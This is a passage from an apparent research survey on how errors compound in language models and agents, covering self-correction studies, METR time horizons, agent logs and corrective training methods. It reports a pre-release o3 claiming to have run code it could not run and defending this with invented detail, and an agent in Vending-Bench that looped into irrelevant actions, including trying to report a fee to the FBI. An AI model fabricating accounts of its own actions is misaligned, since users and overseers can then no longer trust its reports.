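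In a new conversation, GPT-4 recognized that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When asked about their own false justifications separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models had made claims they could have rejected, apparently because those claims were consistent with the first word of their answers. Asking them to think step by step before answering removed most of the wrong answers, though a mistake early in the reasoning could still lead to others.

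Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long factual answers by newer open models. In Qwen3 models, a false or unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too. The increase was 8% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 71% in one with 8 billion.

Those percentages are relative, and the larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall. After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported fell from 74% to 29% as the models grew. Multiplying these figures by the relative increases gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which is about 80% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger one. The larger model is more accurate in both cases, but it loses more of its accuracy after a mistake.

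False claims might also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti partly addressed this by looking only at answers that contained both true and false claims, and then by changing how the model chose words between one unsupported claim and the next. The change made it less likely to choose words on which it disagreed unusually strongly with a more capable model. This prevented between 21% and 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model. What the model writes after one false claim therefore affects whether it makes another, though the correction relied on a model that knew more.

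### Whose mistake it appears to be

Self-delusion depends on who acted, so it is useful to know whether a model responds differently to the same mistake when someone else appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In 14 models that don't reason before answering, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's answer. With a drop of that size, a model that reached the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error would reach it about 21% of the time after its own.

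The models had the knowledge to correct these errors but often didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake, while examples written by reasoning models show this constantly.

Moving mistakes into the user's message helped much less when models had made the mistakes naturally. When Tsui did this, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Many natural mistakes probably come from a lack of knowledge, which changing the speaker can't fix.

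Tsui's comparison also changes when the correction happens, because a model has to interrupt its answer to correct its own error but corrects the user's error in a new answer. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by putting the model's supposed mistakes in earlier, completed turns. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On spatial reasoning problems, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 39% if the user had suggested it and by 37% if it appeared to be the model's own. In programming, one wrong suggestion from the user did more harm than five turns of the model's own mistakes (45% against 36%).

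The order was reversed on controversial questions, where the models abandoned their usual position 28% of the time if the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer and 18% of the time if the user held it. Together, these results don't show that models' own words generally influence them more than other people's do.

Language models trained as assistants can distinguish their own text from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared how Llama-3.1-70B processed its own text and text by four other models. The version trained as an assistant made more certain next-word predictions on its own text, and even more certain ones when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. The base model, trained only on prediction, processed its own text and other models' text in almost the same way. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an internal signal that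 depends on whether identical text appears in the assistant's, the user's or the system's message. A model needs such a signal to treat its own actions differently from those of others, but may not use it correctly.

### Self-delusion or a continued pattern?

Strict self-delusion requires a fact that the writers of the training text knew and the model doesn't, such as who wrote the paper in the "Maxwell" example. The running total involves no such fact, because the model can see both the dictionary and the words. A model that makes more mistakes there therefore isn't drawing false conclusions about the numbers.

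A language model that makes more mistakes after reading its own might be drawing a conclusion about the writer. Douglas and colleagues point out that a predictive model learns to use actions as evidence of who is acting. Someone who has got many sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so a good predictor of that person should predict another mistake. When the model is the one answering, it makes the mistake it predicts. But a simple tendency to continue patterns, with no inference about the writer, would produce the same results.

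Snowballing is closer to self-delusion. A model can't work out whether 9,677 is prime in the single step before it says "No", so the answer is effectively hidden from it. People who say that a number isn't prime have usually found a factor, and the model may treat its own "No" as evidence that 9,677 has a factor. Or it may just have learned that explanations agree with the answers they follow. Zhang and colleagues questioned the model in a new conversation, which shows how it answered without the earlier "No" but not what it would have concluded after it.

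An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by turning the prize-and-frog game into a conversation. In one version, a person who has looked inside says the prize is in box 1. In another, the model has seen nothing and picks box 1 because the experimenter's software chose it at random. In a third, the model reads that a random-number generator picked box 1. The experimenter then asks the model how likely the prize is to be there.

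A model that reasons correctly would raise its estimate that the prize is in box 1 above one half only when the person who looked picked that box. A self-deluded model would also raise it after picking box 1 itself, but not after the generator picked it. If the model just continues patterns, who or what made the pick should matter little, and repeating "box 1" should have a larger effect. The experimenter could also ask where the frog is. After picking box 1, a self-deluded model would say box 2, because it believes the prize is in box 1, while a model that repeats itself would tend to say box 1 again.

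The experiments by Tsui and by Nam and colleagues changed who appeared to be speaking, but not what that speaker could have known. They therefore show that mistakes in the context cause further mistakes, but not that self-delusion is the reason.

### Learning to experiment from other people's records

Despite these failures, a model trained only on records can sometimes learn to act on the world and draw the right conclusions from the results. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a model by behavior cloning on an expert that faced a new system of five linked variables in each episode. The expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others, then used what it had found to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

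In the training records, the fourth variable never influenced the fifth. The model then acted in systems where the fourth was the main influence on the fifth. It ran its own experiments, found the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whatever action had produced the highest value. In a larger version with ten variables, it also learned to test only those marked as relevant, including combinations it had never seen.

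This is consistent with the account of self-delusion by Ortega and colleagues. The expert began each episode without knowing how the variables were linked, and the order of its experiments didn't depend on those links. Its actions therefore revealed nothing about the system beyond what the results showed, so the model could treat its own experiments as it had treated the expert's. An expert who already knew the answer and went straight to the right variable would have left the kind of records that cause self-delusion.

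The result depends on several conditions:

- The records include experiments and their outcomes, so they are more than observations of a system that nobody touched.
- The experiments reveal everything the model needs to know in order to choose well afterwards.
- The model can carry out experiments of its own when it faces a new system. In a follow-up test, watching was not enough.
- In harder tasks, explanations accompany the experiments.

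The last condition mattered in a game where the player had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined the reward. Models learned the game more readily when they also learned to predict sentences explaining what each experiment had shown. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, was tested on a text version. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features determined the reward. Chinchilla could then identify the third feature in new games where that feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

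Much of the text that language models learn from meets these conditions. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging describe what someone tried, what happened and why. But Lampinen and colleagues used small systems with few possible experiments, and experts who made almost no mistakes, so the models had little chance to learn how to recover from a bad experiment. The researchers expect models that also train on their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

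## Records of language agents on long tasks

A language model acts as an agent when software lets it use tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and feeds each result back into its context. A single software task can take hundreds of tool calls. If mistakes compound here as they do in the small experiments, success rates should fall steeply as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects the best-known records for checking this.

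### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself usually needs much less time.

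METR counts a task as long only if it doesn't split easily into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system can be a long task when each fix reveals new problems. The records are therefore relevant to compounding error, which requires later steps to depend on earlier ones.

METR's report of May 2026, as summarized in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, put the best public models at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours) and an 80% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can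 finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's earlier results under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, so the "work week" is a rough figure.

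### Ord's constant-risk model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's earlier data. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves every time the task grows by a fixed amount, as a radioactive sample does over time, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

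P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula p^t again, with t measured in minutes of human work instead of tokens. In the version of the essay that Forethought published, Ord suggests that a task may consist of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. For an agent with a half-life of two hours, the model predicts 25% success on four-hour tasks and 6% on eight-hour tasks. It predicts a success rate of at least 80% only on tasks of up to about 39 minutes.

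In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where κ = 1 gives a constant risk of failure and κ below 1 means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and changed his mind, concluding that agents probably have no constant half-life.

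*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* drops the idea of accumulating risk. It treats an attempt like a chess match between the agent and the task, with the task's strength measured by how long it takes a human. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the agent's horizon and t is the human time. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

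| Human time for the task | Constant risk | Falling risk, κ = 0.7 | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 77% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 65% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16% | 20% |

The curves are close together near the horizon and separate at the ends, so the constant-risk model could fit the early data well without being right. Under constant risk, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, but METR's figure for the 80% horizon in May was 1.5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from constant risk in the records of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks of 2 minutes, although under a constant risk per minute the systems would fail the longer tasks far more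 often.

### Why the curve doesn't show what happens during a task

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling risk of failure during a task can't show that errors compound less or that the agent has become more reliable, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 8 hours on the half of all tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the other half. It will succeed on 45% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, a 45% success rate at two hours would mean only 20% at four. Although the risk is constant during each attempt, it seems to fall with task length because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the half that suits the agent.

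In METR's records of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon, the task length at which it had a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A 50% chance in this range therefore mostly meant that GPT-5 could do some tasks and not others.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, four runs of a task carry four times the risk of one run, so the length at which all four succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which this length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a risk that rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curve seemed to show. An anonymous analysis that Zhao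 discusses also found a rising risk after correcting for differences between tasks.

A rising risk is what compounding error would produce, but I would not put much weight on it, for a reason Zhao gives.

The calculation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for either some number of steps or twice as many and comparing accuracy on the steps common to both. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the drop occurred because the model had to look things up in longer lists.

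Compounding mistakes can't explain that loss, because the preceding steps were the same in both versions. A long task can be harder from its first step, before the agent has made any mistakes. Agents in these records fail more on longer tasks, but we can't tell from the records how much of this comes from accumulated mistakes.

### Research work at OpenAI

METR designs its tasks so that a program can score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the messier tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. It also warns that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement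 may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to delegate.

These figures allow a rough check of the constant-risk model on real work. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so success rates of 46% and 23% on the shorter tasks should fall to 21% and 5% on the longer ones. The actual rates were 35% and 13%. The difficulty-rating curve, which halves the odds of success with each doubling, predicts 30% and 13%, which is closer. Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern, particularly if researchers only delegate long tasks that they expect an agent to manage.

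The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length. Udinmwen (2026) stresses in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Length can't explain a gap that wide unless the coding tasks were several times longer.

### Are long tasks out of reach?

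These results refute the strong version of the error-accumulation argument, which holds that a system generating its output token by token must fail at long tasks. Under the constant-risk model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have a 0.03% chance of failing per minute of human work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that rate halves over the same period, and the records show no sign of a lower limit.

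With the same 40-hour horizon, the constant-risk model predicts 99% success only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes, and the falling-risk curve with κ = 0.7 predicts it only on tasks under 6 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Agents also do worse on ordinary work than the horizons suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside two AI companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which Faisal gives as about 16 and 9 minutes. These ratios don't measure an error in METR's own results, because Naam is comparing an extrapolation with a measurement and the tasks differ in kind as well as length. But they are consistent with METR's finding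 that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

These agents have also had reinforcement learning and can use tools, so their success or failure on a 40-hour task can't be attributed to prediction alone. An agent that runs a test and sees it fail gets evidence from outside its own text and can fix the mistake before building on it. In the theory's terms, tools and checks improve recoverability.

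The models' strengths suggest that the later training matters a great deal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, which cannot be checked automatically, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This fits the idea that training on outcomes extended the time horizon, though tasks without an automatic check may simply be harder.

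### Claims about work that never happened

Some failures in agents' records look like self-delusion. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation it said it had run the code on a laptop outside the chat and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, the model often defended them with more invented detail.

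The cause could be the same as in the "Maxwell" example. People who write "I ran the script and got 7" have nearly always run the script, so a model that writes this without running anything may go on as if it had the result.

Transluce suggested other causes, several of which arise after pre-training. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. A model trained with a code tool may act as if it still had one. The software also deleted o3's private reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model could no longer see that reasoning and had to produce a plausible story. Transluce found such false claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its GPT models of the time. The reasoning models had extra reinforcement learning, which should not have made the problem worse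 if prediction were the whole cause.

When the software records every tool call, a developer can easily catch fabricated actions by comparing what the agent claims to have done with the log. This comparison doesn't reveal false beliefs about the outside world.

### Loops and mistakes that agents don't repair

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows how such a belief can ruin a long run. The agent manages a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Every model tested failed in some runs, even those that usually made a profit. Typically the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then fell into a loop of increasingly irrelevant actions and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed goods had arrived before they had and failed to stock the machine. It then decided the business had closed, and when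 the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

This is close to the theorists' worst case, in which one early error ruins the rest of the run. The agent acted on a delivery it had expected but never observed, and each later message built on the mistake. Self-conditioning could keep the loop going, since the context fills up with the agent's own confused messages. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which the model's context became full, so running out of memory is not a good explanation. But the models are from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't tell from the logs whether current ones break down as often.

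*SWE-agent* (2024) measures a smaller kind of mistake, failed file edits, in an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo that fixed bugs in real software. When the agent set out to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After one failed edit, its chance of eventually succeeding fell to 57.2%.

Compounding error would cause that drop, but so would differences in difficulty. Suppose most edits are easy and a few are very hard. The hard ones account for most of the first failures, so later attempts succeed less often even if a failure has no effect on the agent, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks bends METR's curve. Separating the two explanations would require giving the agent the same edit with and without the failed attempt in its context.

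## Training trials that correct language agents on their own mistakes

Agents' logs show what happened after a mistake, but not what would have happened if the same agent had known how to recover. Training trials provide better evidence of this. Researchers train some identical copies of a model on an expert's full runs and others on corrections of the model's own mistakes, then compare how many tasks each copy completes. The expert, called the *teacher*, is usually a stronger language model, and the model being trained is called the *student*.

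### Whose situations and whose actions

The main training methods for agents differ in whose actions lead to the situations the student trains on and whose actions it learns from. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* that four of these methods fit one formula. Each trains the student to increase w · ln π(a | s), where π is the student's policy, a is the action and s is the situation. The weight w sets how strongly training encourages the action, and a negative weight discourages it.

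| Method | Who brings about the situations | Whose actions the student trains on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of full expert runs | Teacher | Teacher's | Always 1 |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | Student | Student's | How much better the result was than expected |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student's | How much likelier the teacher finds the action than the student does |
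| DAgger-style mixing | Both | Teacher's | Always 1 |

Behavior cloning trains a student model to imitate full expert runs. The student learns from every token the expert wrote, but never encounters situations created by its own mistakes. Outcome-based reinforcement learning covers those situations but gives little guidance, because an 80-turn run may earn only one score. A common version compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails.

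*On-policy distillation* scores every token. The student works on the task alone, and the teacher then calculates the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6. The method works only if the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, which closed models such as Gemini don't provide.

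DAgger-style mixing requires only the teacher's text. The student and teacher take turns acting in the same run, and the student learns what the teacher would do in the resulting situations.

### Letting an expert take over partway

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this to train agents that fix software bugs. The student starts the task, and the expert takes over at a random turn within the first 30 and works to the end. Nobody tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier steps. Software then tests the finished code and discards the runs that fail. The student trains only on the expert's part of the remaining runs. In one of these runs, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert found and fixed it.

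The researchers tested the trained students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Training with these *on-policy expert corrections* raised the share of problems solved, relative to imitating full expert runs alone, by 14% for a student with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger student solved 39.0% of the problems after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs, 4.6 percentage points more than after training on 2,000 full expert runs. Corrections worked best when combined with full runs. The best model solved 40.0% of the problems and was trained on about twice as many full runs as corrected ones.

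Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students drift from the expert. They let each model attempt ten tasks 50 times, used another model to convert the history at every turn into a list of numbers, and calculated the distance between the student's histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Different samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together. Training the students to clone this expert's runs had not prevented the drift.

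This is direct evidence of distribution shift in language agents, but not of compounding error, because the measurement doesn't distinguish a different route to the same fix from a worse one. Comparing early and late takeovers could have shown whether corrections help more where the drift is larger. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the problems. The scores rise in the expected order, but the first and last groups differ by only eight problems. With these small training sets, none of the students did much better than the 31.2% they solved at the start.

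### When a student's own successes do harm

Lauffer and colleagues also trained students on their own runs that had passed the tests. This barely helped the smaller student and made the larger one much worse. Including the student's part of the corrected runs did similar damage to the larger student. Its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which removed nearly all the benefit of training on the expert's part, but the change made no difference to the smaller student.

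A successful run can contain a lot of bad work. Some agents read one file after another for 20 turns or more, or repeated an identical action three times in a row, and still fixed the bug. Such runs made up only 8.5% of the corrected runs for the smaller student model. When the researchers left them in the training data, the model scored 11% instead of 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of problems. It had scored 13.3% before any of this training. The repeated actions are nearly identical, so they have a large combined effect on what the model learns.

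Douglas and colleagues improved players in toy games by retraining them on wins. Those games lasted only a few moves, so a win was good evidence that each move was good. Success in a long software task is much weaker evidence about any one action. The harm that Lauffer and colleagues found does not show that reinforcement learning would fail on such tasks, because reinforcement learning also discourages the actions in failed runs.

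### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues followed the original DAgger more closely. The teacher states what it would do at every turn, and the student trains on all of these answers. A random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher acts less often as training continues. The teacher's actions early in training keep a weak student from getting stuck.

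They compared this with the other methods on two Qwen3 students, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that each student solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Full expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
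| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat on-policy distillation, the strongest of the other standard methods, by 3.9 points (about 18 problems) for the smaller student and 3.6 points (about 17 problems) for the larger. On another 100 problems from the same collection as the training tasks, it led by only one and three problems, respectively. The ranking was the same for both students, so it is more convincing than the exact size of the gains.

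Most of the improvement came from ordinary imitation of full expert runs, which roughly doubled the smaller student's score and tripled the larger one's. Mixing added another 4.4 and 6.4 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning's low scores are weak evidence about the method, because it used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods used 2,338.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's probabilities differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. Training on full expert runs first reduced the difference from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training raised it to 0.126. With mixing, the difference stayed near 0.10. This measure compares what the two models would do in the same situation, so it is better evidence than the distance between histories that expert runs alone leave part of the student's behavior uncorrected.

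### One turn of correction or the whole rest of the task

A teacher can correct a single action, which shows the agent what to do next, or continue the task from there, which also shows how the recovery works out. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *MobileLLM-R2* while developing a 2.5-billion-parameter model that can run on a phone. They started every method from the same 12,180 attempts and tested the resulting models on tasks that require several rounds of tool use.

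| Training | Accuracy | Tokens the student learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.25% | – |
| On-policy distillation | 19.00% | 35.0 million |
| Teacher's next turn only | 24.88% | 19.6 million |
| Teacher continues to the end | 30.75% | 14.8 million |
| Teacher continues, successful endings only | 16.50% | 3.9 million |

Letting the teacher continue to the end gave the best result with less than half as much training text as distillation, so the amount of text can't explain its advantage. Failed tool calls fell from 7.63% to 0.99% of the steps that used tools. After a failed action, the model tried the same thing again 8% of the time, down from 74%. The benefit did not extend to tasks where a function the model needed was missing. Accuracy on those was 17.0%, compared with 19.5% for one-turn correction and 16.0% at the start.

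Keeping only the continuations that succeeded removed most of the gain. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of difficult recoveries, since only 37.2% of the continuations passed the check. But the filter also cut the training text by almost three-quarters, and they did not compare filtered and unfiltered training on equal amounts of text.

Other tests suggest that the teacher needn't always finish the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), from Stanford University and New York University, varied the length of the teacher's continuation. In a question-answering task that required Wikipedia searches, two or three turns worked as well as a full continuation. On command-line tasks, three turns raised the score by 7.8 points over one turn and came within 0.6 points of a full continuation. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, five turns came within 1.8 points of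 a full continuation. Together with the MobileLLM-R2 result, this suggests that one turn is often too short to show a recovery, and that a few turns contain most of what the student needs.

In the same trials, the researchers measured the cost of the teacher's work, including runs they later discarded. Training on corrections beat the best result from training on full expert runs by 0.5 points in question answering at 20% lower cost, and by 5.4 points on command-line tasks at 83% lower cost. In ALFWorld the lead was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as one-turn corrections in question answering, but needed more than four times the computing budget. Discarding unsuccessful continuations had no clear effect on accuracy, unlike in the MobileLLM-R2 trial.

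### Pivotal mistakes

These comparisons show that corrections help, but none measures how often a single mistake causes a run to fail. He, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PIVOTOPD* using ALFWorld, where a program with full knowledge of the house can calculate the shortest way to finish a task from any point. They define a *pivotal mistake* as an action that makes the shortest remaining solution longer or makes the task impossible. If the task is to heat an egg, picking up a tomato is a pivotal mistake because the agent must put it down again.

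Three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, attempted 140 tasks with a limit of 30 turns. Of their 262 failed runs, 155 (59%) contained a pivotal mistake. The first pivotal mistake came at a median turn between 8 and 12, depending on the model. The models then used another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

The researchers took the 72 failed runs in which the 8-billion-parameter model had made such a mistake. In each run, they went back to a chosen turn, made one change, and let the model continue playing from there.

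| Change | Success when replayed |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 7% |
| The program supplies the action at a later turn | 17% |
| The program supplies the action at the pivotal turn | 59% |
| The mistake stays, and the program supplies the next two actions | 58% |

This experiment compares the same run with and without the mistake, so it can isolate the mistake's effect, which the logs of long tasks could not. One early action decided the outcome in about half of these 72 runs. The mistake rarely made success impossible, since two turns of guidance afterwards helped as much as preventing it. In the terms of DAgger's guarantee, the tasks were highly recoverable, but the model had not learned how to recover.

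The model also gave its wrong actions a median probability of 0.999, which explains why letting it choose again didn't help. It would probably make the same mistake every time it reached the same point, whereas the popular formula p^t assumes a small, independent risk of error at each step.

In the remaining 41% of failures, the agent made no pivotal mistake. It never moved further from the goal but ran out of turns before reaching it. He and colleagues add that the models could see only their last five turns, so limited memory may explain some of the wasted effort.

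### Why students rarely learn a recovery they never try

He and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with on-policy distillation. The teacher was a copy of the student that received extra hints, rather than a stronger model. Distillation reduced failures from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. Nearly all the improvement came from attempts that had previously just run out of time.

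The model learned to avoid the actions it had got wrong. Their median probability fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the correct action still had a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn, so the model had mostly replaced one wrong action with another.

The reason lies in the way both reinforcement learning and this kind of distillation use the student's own actions. If the student chooses the right action with probability p, the average push that training gives it is

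p × (weight of the right action − average weight)

Suppose the right action has a weight 5 higher than average. The push is 0.5 if the student already chooses that action one time in ten, but only 0.005 if the student chooses it one time in a thousand, however badly the student needs to learn it. At that rate, eight attempts would include the action at least once only 0.8% of the time. Otherwise, a method that scores only what the student did has nothing to reward.

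Some versions of distillation partly avoid this. The version in the MobileLLM-R2 trial compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, so it can encourage a token the student didn't choose. But the run still continues from the student's choice, so the student isn't trained on what would have followed the better token. This may be why the phone model learned more from corrections in which the teacher acted.

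PivotOPD, the method that He and colleagues propose, supplies the missing examples of recovery. After each run, a teacher model picks out turns where the student may have gone wrong and suggests a better action for each. It also suggests actions for the next one or two turns, starting from the situation the mistake created. A copy of the student receives the suggested action as a hint and writes out reasoning that leads to it. The student then trains on that text without seeing the hint. The teacher doesn't need the program that gives the shortest solution. In 78% of the failed runs tested, at least one of the turns it picked was within one turn of the first pivotal mistake.

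The researchers tested recovery directly by putting four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model back into the 72 situations just after a pivotal mistake. The original model recovered 8.3% of the time, the distilled model 20.3%, PivotOPD without recovery training 45.8%, and the full method 72.7%.

The effect on overall success was smaller. In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, PivotOPD completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks, against 72.5% for a version trained only to prevent mistakes. The large gain in recovery may add little to overall success because a model that has learned to avoid a mistake seldom needs to recover from it. Giving the same hints at random turns resulted in only 62.6%, so the timing of the corrections mattered more than adding recovery training.

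He and colleagues also report a gain of 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.2 points for standard distillation. In that version, they examined only the last action of a failed run and included no recovery training, so the gain doesn't show that learning to recover helps on software tasks.

### Drift or poor advice

On-policy distillation trains the student in situations the student itself reaches, but it does worse than it should if distribution shift were the only problem. One explanation is that the teacher's advice gets worse in those situations. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found that as a student's text gets longer, the teacher's predictions become less confident and distinguish less well between good and bad continuations. Their method for countering this raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on mathematics and programming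 tests by 2.57 points. *DTDD* (2026) adds that a teacher's signal can suit the student poorly even before any errors have built up.

In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) tested whether the teacher is really unable to act well in the situations the student reaches. They found the turns where an untrained student disagreed most with its teacher, and let the teacher take over from each one eight times.

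| Environment | Student continues | Teacher takes over | Teacher alone from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 39.9% | 44.2% | 63.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 6.1% | 10.2% | 33.5% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 18.6% | 27.5% | 32.0% |

Zhao and Yu conclude that the student had not drifted beyond what the teacher could handle. The teacher succeeded more often than the student in all three environments, and in ALFWorld at least one takeover succeeded in 45% of the runs that the student lost. But the last column, which comes from separate evaluation tasks, suggests that these situations were hard for the teacher too. In WebShop, the teacher succeeded less than a third as often after taking over as when it worked alone from the start. The experiment shows that drift is not the whole explanation, but drift could still be a large part of it.

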